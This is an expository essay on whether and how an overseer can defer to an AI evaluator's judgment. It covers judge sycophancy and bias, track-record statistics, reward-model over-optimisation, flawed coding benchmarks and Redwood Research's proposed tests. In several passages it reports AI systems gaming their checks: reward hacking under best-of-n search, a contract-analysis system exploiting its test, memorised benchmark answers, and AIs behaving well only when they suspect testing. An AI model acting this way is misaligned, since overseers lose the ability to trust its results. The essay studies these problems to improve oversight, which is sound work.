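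Arithmetic is probably the easier part of the patch case, though. In the protein world, the researchers' probabilities determined the right answer, but nobody has given the patch evaluator the true share of harmful patches that run on exposed servers, and code can't correct a bad guess. The engineer may do best to ask separately for the 5% and for how common exposed servers are among harmful and harmless patches. Then she can check each figure and do the multiplication herself.

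### Labels from people who lacked the evidence

An evaluator trained on human labels learns what the labellers concluded, and they may not have known X either. Suppose a company trains an evaluator on 1,000 patches, of which 115 run on exposed servers. Twenty of those 115 are harmful, as are 30 of the other 885. The records show which server each patch runs on, but the labellers looked only at the code. They marked 5% of the patches in each group as harmful, or about 6 of the 115 and 44 of the 885.

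Their labels have the right total, 50, so they appear well calibrated, but they don't reflect the difference between 17.4% and 3.4%. An evaluator that reproduced them perfectly would learn that the server makes no difference. When the engineer tells it about the exposed server, it will still answer 5%, and she will conclude that a better judge than herself has considered the fact and found it unimportant. More training on the same labels would only make the evaluator ignore the server more consistently.

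Other errors come from a connection between the evaluator and the model it is judging, as with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *MM-JudgeBias* concluded that impartiality remains fragile when a judge is also one of the models under evaluation. But models don't always grade their own work less accurately than other models' work. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) had two models grade replies to people seeking romantic advice and compared the grades with human scores. Gemini 3 Flash's grades were closer to the human scores on GPT-5 Mini's replies than on its own, while GPT-5 Mini's grades were closer on its own replies than on Gemini's.

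Preference leakage is a less obvious bias. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured students trained on text from a model related to the judge. A likely reason is that the student picks up the larger model's habits, which the judge tends to rate highly. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. An overseer who avoids using the same model as both author and judge could still get biased judgments, because the connection runs through training data she may never see.

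Judges that look very different can make the same errors. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt led judges to reverse their verdicts, and the estimates for typed decision models and for 2026 language models correlated at 0.95. At least five of the eight typed decision models began as language models, which may partly explain the correlation, but the researchers note that the prompts may also have been difficult for any judge.

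The engineer may mistake the evaluator's approval for an independent check of the patch. If the coding agent and the evaluator both learned from programs in which this kind of security check was redundant, the evaluator will probably approve removing it for the same bad reason that the agent proposed removing it. Giving the evaluator more facts about the patch won't necessarily help, because it has learned to draw the wrong conclusion from such facts. The two systems' agreement is weaker evidence the more often they fail on the same cases.

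### The same fact, stated three ways

The engineer can check for several of these failures by varying her message and keeping everything else the same. She asks for one verdict without X, one with X stated neutrally, one with its negation stated just as neutrally, and one with X stated alongside her own opinion. She uses a new session for each version so that no earlier answer is part of the input.

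The following results are invented.

| What the evaluator receives | Probability of harm | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Code and test results only** | 5% | |
| **"Outsiders can reach the server."** | 17% | × 4 |
| **"Outsiders cannot reach the server."** | 3% | × 0.6 |
| **"Outsiders can reach the server, and I'm very worried about this patch."** | 45% | × 16 |

The server accounts for 12 points of the increase from 5% to 45%. The other 28 points are a response to her alarm, not to X. The server multiplied the odds by 4, and her alarm multiplied them by 4 again.

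If she had sent only the last version, she would have blocked the patch, because the company's limit is 30%. She would also have thought that a better judge had roughly endorsed her own estimate of 51%. The neutral version gives 17%, so the company would allow the patch.

The engineer's alarm might be evidence if it reflects something she hasn't put into words. Atwell and colleagues accounted for this possibility by adding a version in which someone other than the user holds the opinion. For GPT-4o mini, this version produced most of the shift, 0.32 out of 0.40 in log odds, so the model was mainly responding to opinions in general. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, another person's opinion had almost no effect in the expected direction, but changing it to the user's own added 0.62. The engineer could do the same test by attributing her worry to an unnamed colleague. If the evaluator's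 answer then fell from 45% to 20%, most of the effect would have come from presenting the worry as her own.

An effect of 28 points is large by that study's standard. The user's opinion shifted Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 0.15 in log odds, which would raise 17% to about 19%. The largest shift, in a very small Llama model, would raise 17% to about 40%.

The negation checks whether the evaluator is responding to the sentence's meaning or only to its mention of outsiders and servers. If the negation had produced 12% instead of 3%, both sentences would have raised the probability of harm, and much of the apparent response to X would have been a response to the topic. The figures would also have been incoherent, since the original 5% has to lie between the probability given X and the probability given its negation. The actual figures of 17% and 3% meet that condition, and together with the 5% they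 imply that the evaluator had treated an exposed server as about 14% likely before she mentioned it. She can judge whether that is plausible for programs like this one.

She should also run every version several times. If the neutral version's results range from 14% to 20% across runs, a two-point difference between versions means nothing. The versions should be about the same length, with the new sentence in the same place. It would help if a colleague who doesn't know her view wrote the neutral sentences, because people don't always notice when their own writing sounds alarmed.

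She also shouldn't judge an evaluator only by how little her opinion affects it. If an evaluator gave 5% for every version, her alarm wouldn't change its answer, but neither would the server. The server may really be irrelevant, the evaluator may not respond enough to evidence, or its labels may have come from people who never looked at servers. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It can only show whether the evaluator responds to X and little else, and an evaluator that responds only to X can still give it the wrong weight. To learn whether 17% is a good answer, she needs to know what happened to similar patches.

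### Are human advisors any more separable?

A doctor doesn't apply one fixed way of judging to whatever symptoms a patient reports, either. A frightened patient may get a different diagnosis from a calm one with the same rash. Atwell and colleagues cite experiments in which people neglected how common something was to begin with, changed their minds too little, or became more polarised after seeing evidence. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which fake references and attractive formatting influenced human judges of text as well as artificial ones. If separating judgment from evidence requires perfect coherence and indifference to wording, no human can qualify as a guru.

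This objection is right that Elga's formula is an approximation for real advisors, and it would be unfair to reject AI evaluators for faults that people accept in their doctors. The figures above also don't show that evaluators are worse than people, since most of the studies had no human comparison.

But an overseer can learn much more about how an AI evaluator responds than a patient can learn about his doctor, because the overseer can give the same evaluator every version of a case, with no memory of the others. A doctor who has heard a patient's fears can't diagnose him again as though she hadn't. A second doctor could hear the same symptoms described calmly, but if she disagreed, the reason might be the calm description or a difference between the doctors. Researchers can send different versions of a case to hundreds of doctors and learn how doctors respond on average, but the patient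 still wouldn't know how his own doctor responds.

Repetition works well when an evaluator is consistent. When Lukassen and colleagues resent an unchanged prompt about an ordinary user question, six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, so almost any change in those models' verdicts after the prompt is edited must come from the edit. The 2026 language models repeated between about 91% and 98%. The most expensive of these language models cost about $7.30 per thousand judgments, so running four versions ten times each would cost about 30 cents, although judging a long program would cost more than judging the short answers in that study.

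This makes an evaluator's failures easier to find if the overseer looks for them, but it doesn't make the evaluator's judgment any easier to separate from its evidence than a doctor's. Someone who types in her worries and accepts the first answer may be worse off than the patient, because she has had less practice at noticing when a machine's answer is just what she wants to hear. The results also apply to only one version of one evaluator, so a new model under the same product name would need a new test.

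### How much of the distinction survives

A model's judgment and its susceptibility to influence seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers instead selected 1,000 weights for their role in responding to reliable sources, about a third were the same. Developers therefore can't easily stop an overseer's opinion from unduly influencing a model without also making the model less responsive to her evidence.

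Studying the evaluator's behaviour looks more promising. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many different responses from each model to infer an underlying belief about a case, then checked how much of that belief a single question could recover. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the responses. For weak models, it had much less. So a capable model's stated probability summarises something fairly stable, even if an overseer can shift it.

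The engineer can treat the evaluator's judgment as a pattern in its answers rather than a thing inside it. If, on a given kind of question, neutral wordings of X get similar answers and the answers to X and its negation are consistent, she can take the neutral answer as the evaluator's conditional opinion and apply the guru formula. The answers needn't match exactly. If neutral wordings give answers from 12% to 22%, all of them are below the company's limit of 30%, so she doesn't have to decide which is the evaluator's true opinion. If the answers range from 12% to 45%, the evaluator has no settled opinion about the server that she could defer to.

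The distinction fails altogether where the training labels never reflected facts like X. The evaluator may still read code far better than she does, and she should still start from its 5%, but it has no judgment about servers for her to defer to. If she can't find another advisor who does, she has to use her own estimate of the danger, giving it the reduced weight that her record of such estimates supports.

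## How can an overseer tell that an evaluator judges better?

Before the engineer can use the guru formula, she has to decide whether the evaluator's judgment deserves deference. Elga leaves open how to rate an advisor's judgment. He calls this a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter", as broad as the question of when any batch of evidence supports any hypothesis.

If the engineer rated the evaluator by whether its verdicts seemed right to her, the weaker judge would again be marking the stronger one, as when she had to decide which answers were crazy. She would give full marks to an evaluator that made exactly her mistakes, and would think that one that caught the faults she misses was raising a lot of false alarms.

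The engineer can't tell whether the evaluator judges better than she does just by comparing its verdicts with her own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn which horses won. If one of them were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge, with no results to support this. For the same reason, the engineer can't side with the evaluator in every disagreement and then count those disagreements as evidence that it judges better. She needs results that are established independently of both her verdicts and the evaluator's.

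### What a track record shows

Elga counts an advisor as your superior if she is more than 50% likely to be right when the two of you disagree. An overseer can estimate this probability from a record of checked cases. Suppose the evaluator classifies 90% of patches correctly, the engineer classifies 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patches, on average, only the evaluator is right on 180 (90% × 20%) and only the engineer is right on 80 (80% × 10%). They disagree on these 260 patches, and the evaluator is right on 69% of them.

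In general, if the evaluator's accuracy is a and the person's is h, the evaluator is right in this share of their disagreements:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The ratio of their odds of being right matters more than the gap between their accuracies. Here the evaluator's odds are 9 to 1 and the engineer's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the evaluator is right. If their accuracies were 99% and 98%, a gap of only one percentage point, the evaluator would still be right in 67% of disagreements.

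But their errors are rarely independent. The overseer and the evaluator may both miss the same subtle fault, and an evaluator trained on labels from people like her will tend to repeat their mistakes. The table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% and changes only the number of patches, out of 1,000, that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Evaluator right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
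|---|---|---|---|
| **20 (independent errors)** | 260 | 69% | 97% |
| **50** | 200 | 75% | 94% |
| **80** | 140 | 86% | 91% |
| **100** | 100 | 100% | 89% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for siding with the evaluator in a disagreement, because she makes more of the same mistakes it does. They also make agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, then when both approve or both reject a patch, they have a 3% chance of being wrong. In the last row the chance is 11%, slightly higher than the evaluator's overall error rate, so her agreement is no reason to trust its verdict more.

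An overseer can find out who judges better by checking only the cases where she and the evaluator disagree, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. Suppose a security team checks 20 disputed patches and finds that the evaluator was right about 14. If the overseer and the evaluator were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the evaluator would still occur about 6% of the time. If the evaluator was right about 28 of 40, the chance would be under 1%. But checking only disagreements doesn't show how many errors the two share. To estimate that, the team also has to pay for checks on patches the two agree about, and those checks will probably be the first to be cut from the budget.

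### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose the security team checks 300 of the evaluator's verdicts and finds no errors. If the evaluator's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n verdicts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 300 and p is 1%. So the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3/n. If the team had found one error, the limit would be about 1.6%.

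An error rate of 1% may be fine for typos but terrible for security. If one bad patch does as much harm as 1,000 good ones do good, then patches that are bad 1% of the time do about ten times more harm than good overall. The team would need to check 30,000 cases without finding an error to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

The 300 checked cases are weaker evidence if the overseer cares mainly about missed harm. If 5% of patches are harmful, only about 15 of the 300 are. The other 285 don't test for missed harm, since an evaluator that approved everything would get them right. Even if the evaluator catches all 15, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 18% of harmful patches. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would have to check about 6,000 ordinary patches, enough to include 300 harmful ones.

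The rule also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of the cases where she will rely on the evaluator. If the team checked whichever patches were quickest to test, the 1% applies only to patches that are quick to test.

### A record for one task and a decision about another

An evaluator's record can stop applying without anyone making a mistake. The company may start writing a different kind of program, the supplier may replace the model behind the evaluator, or someone may start using the verdicts for a new purpose. For instance, an evaluator that has only approved or blocked single patches might start choosing between several patches for the same fault. This is best-of-n selection, in which a system produces n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

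*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that an evaluator's overall record can be a poor predictor of how well it picks the best of several responses. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Across all the responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would regard as decent. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

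Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good responses from every model and others got poor ones, and the judge could tell these prompts apart. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When the judge compared two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement from choosing between them, up from 21%, although the test included some very easy pairs.

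A judge can lose the ability to tell a model's outputs apart while the model is training on its scores. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a small language model graded the reasoning of another model during training and gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 sampled outputs. Scores that are nearly all the same can't guide training. The judge might do well on a test with plenty of obviously bad reasoning, but the model being trained had stopped producing much that the judge would mark down.

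### Selecting for the score

Best-of-n selection also changes which outputs reach the overseer. Suppose a score equals true quality plus a random error, and that the two vary equally. If the average score is 0, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, because on average half of its score is error. The error in the winning score tends to grow with the number of candidates. If this were the only problem, the winning output would tend to be worse than its score suggested, but choosing higher scores would still mean choosing higher quality on average.

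Selecting outputs by an evaluator's score, or training a model to raise that score, can eventually lower true quality while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. An evaluator learns from typical outputs, but a search through thousands of candidates turns up strange ones that it hasn't learned to judge. Some of these get very high scores because they have features that accompanied quality in the training data but don't indicate it in these outputs.

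Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's outputs for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

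They described the curves using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α describes how quickly selection improves the gold score at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit diminishes. The gold score peaks when d = α/2β. The following scores use invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 and measure improvement over a single unselected output.

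| Candidates (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| **43** | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| **1,000** | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| **60,000** | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these values, the best of 1,000 candidates is only slightly better than the best of four, and the best of 60,000 is barely better than the first one the model writes. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000.

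For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Training moved the model much further from its starting point than selection did for the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two methods. The two looked similar when plotted against the proxy score instead. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data did better, though Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A penalty on moving away from the original model worked only like stopping training early.

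These were GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was another network. More recent work has found the same rise and fall when the chosen answers are checked for correctness. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model produce up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew. On BigBench-Hard, a harder and more varied set, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

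Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they lower its score. The table gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
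|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model** | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| **Reward model with caution** | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| **Caution only** | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution helped in every case. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's scores and picking the most typical answer worked best. Someone who had tested the reward model only on school problems, where it was useful, would not have known that using it would make results worse on BigBench-Hard.

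Better evaluators may stay reliable for longer when models are trained against them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against two kinds of judge and scored the results with a larger one. Models trained against judges that gave verdicts without reasoning showed severe over-optimisation, while the larger judge's scores kept rising for models trained against judges that reasoned first, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This is encouraging, but the larger judge was also a language model, so the sudden improvement could reflect either better answers or answers that merely score well with both judges.

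Other remedies give partial protection. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation without removing it. In a study of robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), choosing at random among candidates, with better odds for higher scores, brought only modest gains. The rise and fall in quality is one of four patterns that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes. Quality can also keep rising, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. An overseer needs some measure of quality other than the score to find out which pattern she is facing.

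So the engineer should ask how many versions of the patch the coding agent tried, and whether it could see the evaluator's scores as it worked. If the patch is a first draft, she can judge a 5% probability of harm by the evaluator's record on first drafts. If the agent submitted 200 versions and kept the one with the lowest probability, she needs the evaluator's record on patches chosen by the same kind of search. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that under optimisation, the evaluator's accuracy among high-quality outputs is what counts. She would learn little about that accuracy from a random sample of the 200 versions, because the evaluator would have rejected most of them.

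*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recounts a case from Wahi in which a contract-analysis system passed all 47 cases in a test by exploiting the evaluation, but passed 68.1% in a clean run.

### When the answer key is wrong

An evaluator's track record is only as reliable as the answers used to score it. Even the careful raters who supplied the answers for Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study may have made mistakes.

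Errors in the key matter most when the evaluator is good. Suppose the key is right about 95% of patches and the evaluator about 98%, with independent errors. The evaluator will match the key on only 93.2% of patches, and by the disagreement formula, the key will be wrong in 72% of the mismatches. If the evaluator were right about 90% of patches, the key would be wrong in 32% of the mismatches. A perfect evaluator would score 95%, while one that had memorised the key, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

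Software benchmarks have had both problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming faults, each with tests that a model's repair has to pass. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed every candidate problem to remove unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one repair had to include a function called get_annotation, and a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

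That makes about 82 defective problems, or one in six of the set. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the defective ones could score at most about 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%, but their training data had included some of the answers. The problems came from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original repair or specific wording from a problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible to solve from the description.

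OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests again rejected correct work, but others passed incomplete repairs. Pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through incomplete repairs, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

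Estimates of the number of broken tasks differ. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. In OpenAI's audit, people working with AI investigators counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. The engineers flagged more than twice as many tasks for having tests that were too lenient. The AI investigators may have been worse at noticing when a test lets bad work through, which would be a worrying weakness in a system for checking answer keys, or the engineers may just have been stricter.

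These benchmarks grade programmers, but an evaluator's record depends on the same kind of answer key. When the evaluator and the key disagree, the engineer should have someone recheck the case before counting it as the evaluator's error. She should also have some of the cases where they agree rechecked, because corrections to the disagreements alone can only raise the evaluator's score.

### Cases nobody can check

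Some verdicts have no answer key to check them against. For example, the engineer may want to know whether a patch contains a fault that no one at the company could find. She can still test the evaluator on faults she planted herself, since it is much easier to create a fault and remember where it is than to find someone else's.

Suppose an overseer hides 60 faults in a batch of patches and the evaluator catches 54 of them, or 90%. It also reports 18 real faults that nobody had planted. If it catches real faults as often as planted ones, there were about 20 real faults and it missed two. But somebody had to think of the planted faults, so the real ones may be harder to catch. If the evaluator catches only half of the real ones, there were 36 and it missed 18, and she couldn't tell from the results which figure was right. She can reduce this problem by planting copies of faults that caused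 real accidents after people had missed them.

Other questions can be settled by waiting to see what happens. If the evaluator gives each of 200 patches a 5% chance of causing a security incident within a year, about ten should cause one if its estimates are accurate. The engineer can count incidents without being a good judge of code. But she sees only what happens to patches that someone installed. If the evaluator blocked a harmless patch, nobody will find out unless the company installs a few blocked patches on a machine where they can do no damage.

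When an overseer can't check work, she has to extrapolate from cases she can check. Suppose an evaluator is right about 96% of patches that take an expert an hour to check, 93% of those that take a day, and 90% of those that take a week. If the decline stays gradual, its accuracy on patches that would take months might be somewhat below 90%. But its accuracy might drop sharply on patches too hard for any training label to have been reliable. Researchers call staying accurate on cases harder than those used in training "easy-to-hard generalisation".

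Weak-to-strong generalisation is the related hope that a capable model can learn from labels worse than its own best judgment. The engineer could test for it by training an evaluator only on junior staff's labels, then comparing its answers with those of senior staff on cases the seniors can settle. If the juniors are right 75% of the time and the evaluator 85%, it has done more than learn to copy them. If it repeats their mistakes, she should expect an evaluator trained on senior labels to repeat the seniors' mistakes too, on cases that nobody can settle.

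Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers this problem at its most extreme. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, asks how people could decide to hand over nearly all the work of making AI safe, including the design of later systems and decisions about strategy. It suggests several kinds of test:

- Give the AI a research problem in a field that people understand well, such as string theory, after keeping the known results out of its training data.
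- Have it do trial projects in the field where it will actually work, beginning with ones that can't do much harm.
- See whether it can reproduce or improve on research that was finished but never published.
- Ask it for forecasts, without having trained it to forecast, and wait for the outcomes.

Unpublished research avoids the trouble with SWE-bench because the answers exist but the model can't have read them. Redwood would also vary the quality of supervision during training and the length of the tasks, and measure how behaviour changes on harder tasks. If performance falls sharply whenever supervision gets slightly worse, people should expect trouble on tasks they can hardly supervise. Developers can check whether they have tuned a system to its tests by choosing a training method with a cheap test and then judging the result with a better one.

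Trials can also be long. An AI that works 50 times as fast as a person could take a few weeks or months to finish a project that would take people several years. Redwood suggests that a trial might last a fifth as long as the work the AI would later do unsupervised, so people would have to extrapolate by a factor of only five. The bigger obstacle is judging the finished project. For messy conceptual work, Redwood thinks this could take experts many months or even years, because checking such work may be no easier than doing it.

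Redwood expects these tests to help developers improve their systems but not to give a high level of assurance. Its argument also sets aside AIs that behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. Such an AI could pass every test on the list, so an overseer needs a separate reason to rule out such behavior before she relies on any of them.

### Can someone who knows little hire an expert?

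The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can delegate work they don't understand. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he recalls a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client takes this for reluctance. Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance is usually the main obstacle to outsourcing, so a cleverer expert wouldn't remove it.

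Wentworth adds that the video is optimistic, because the client has at least found a real expert. Someone who knows little about a field can't easily tell experts from confident fools. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that a company without taste can't fix its products by hiring a great designer, because it won't recognise one. The client may also never find out that anything went wrong, and people can't learn from failures they don't notice. With AI, the same ignorance affects which behaviour people reward in training.

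Defenders of outsourcing reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could have invented the proof that there are infinitely many primes, but many can follow it. If people could never recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced, arguments would rarely change anyone's mind, and even someone who had made AI safe couldn't convince others of it. An AI could also learn to explain its work in the way that best helps its audience check it, although an explanation can persuade an ignorant client without being sound.

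The reply is right about much work, but it helps much more with some verdicts than with others. If the evaluator reports that outsiders can get past the login page, it can give the engineer the exact steps to try. She doesn't need to be good at security to see a stranger's account open on her screen. If the evaluator reports that the patch is safe, it can't give her a similar demonstration. The report means the evaluator looked for a way in and didn't find one, and to judge how thorough the search was, she would need to know where a good attacker would look.

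Wentworth accepts that a client who understands a little more will ask slightly better questions and miss slightly fewer failures, so he advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to study alignment themselves. The engineer could spend a week learning how attackers get into servers like hers. She would still be a worse judge of code than the evaluator, but she could test it with more realistic faults and so better judge how far to trust it when it reports none.

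## Do people with private knowledge improve on an AI's verdict?

The engineer will sometimes have information the evaluator lacks, however well the evaluator does in tests. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for acting on such information in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always does. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

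Meehl mostly favored formulas, though. Researchers have known since his book that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*). He warned that people who are free to depart from a formula too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding it.

Overriding a formula too often can lose more correct answers than it gains, as an invented example shows. A formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. In 20 of the 100 it gets wrong, there is a fact like the broken leg that would tell anyone to expect the opposite. Someone who overrides the formula in only those 20 cases raises the score to 920. If she also overrides it in 60 cases that merely look like exceptions, and the formula is right in 54 of them, she loses 54 correct answers and gains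 6, so the score falls to 872. At that rate, if she overrides the formula in more than 25 false exceptions along with the 20 real ones, she will score lower than the formula would alone.

A broken leg is also an unusually easy fact to interpret. If it divides the odds of a trip to the cinema by 1,000, the probability falls from 90% to about 1%. Someone who thought it divided the odds by 100 would still say about 8%, so even a poor judge would get the right answer. The exposed server is harder, because whether the company blocks the patch depends on whether the engineer or the evaluator interprets that fact correctly.

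### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares how well people and an AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. It reports the difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

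Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would be at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. Adding people made results worse when the AI was the better party, but adding the AI improved results when people were better.

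This is roughly what we would expect from Meehl's warning, since people who are worse than the AI will still change some of its answers. But the comparison is demanding, because a combination can beat people working alone and still count as a failure if the AI alone did better. Random error also tends to inflate the higher of the two solo scores. Suppose people, the AI and the combination were all equally good, and each average score had a random error of about 0.1 standard deviations. The higher solo score would still beat the combination by about 0.06 on average, so random error could account for some of the 0.23.

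A newer estimate is lower still, with an average of 0.35 standard deviations below the better party (interval 0.18 to 0.52). It comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which describes a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find and screen papers and extract the results under minimal human supervision. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the lower estimate isn't good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. Anyone who relies on it is also deferring to AI evaluators about how papers should be read. Its rough agreement with the earlier figure is some reassurance, though the two analyses presumably share many experiments.

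*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the original meta-analysis and found that most also left out features that help people learn, such as telling them the right answer afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that studies with this feedback had better results. When people got feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with people and AI together doing better than either alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse performance. The researchers say that only experiments that vary the feedback directly could confirm these patterns.

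Both meta-analyses pool many kinds of task, so the engineer can't learn from either average what happens when a person knows a relevant fact that the AI lacks. Field studies in which people routinely had such facts are more useful for this question.

### Social workers who had heard the allegation

When someone in a large Colorado county reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday to decide whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30% of reports. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happened when these teams could see a risk score.

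The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. A fairly simple statistical model, trained on about 500,000 past records, calculates it mainly from the household's earlier contact with the agency. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it didn't, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. The model isn't given the present allegation, so a child with no history could get a low score even when the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The workers learned about cases like this before the trial began.

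For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households so that teams could see scores for some families and not others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The researchers then used hospital records to measure harm to the children, combining six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment into one index.

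Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, although this result was less certain (p = 0.068). The share of children with extreme harm, the worst 1% in the trial, fell by 60%. This result is statistically strong, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

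The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they didn't get these results by following the score. But they made better choices about which families to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, the agency found injuries in about 11%, up from 6%.

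The trial can't show directly whether the workers' private information helped, because every team heard the allegation, whether or not it saw the algorithm's score. Grimon and Mills varied only access to the score, so they measured what the algorithm added to the workers' judgment. To measure what the workers added to the algorithm, they would have needed a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which the law prohibited.

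They instead simulated such a group by supposing that the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that skipping the visit would have done no harm to children whom the workers had investigated but the algorithm would not have. Under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, teams with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation therefore has weaker support than the finding that the score helped the teams.

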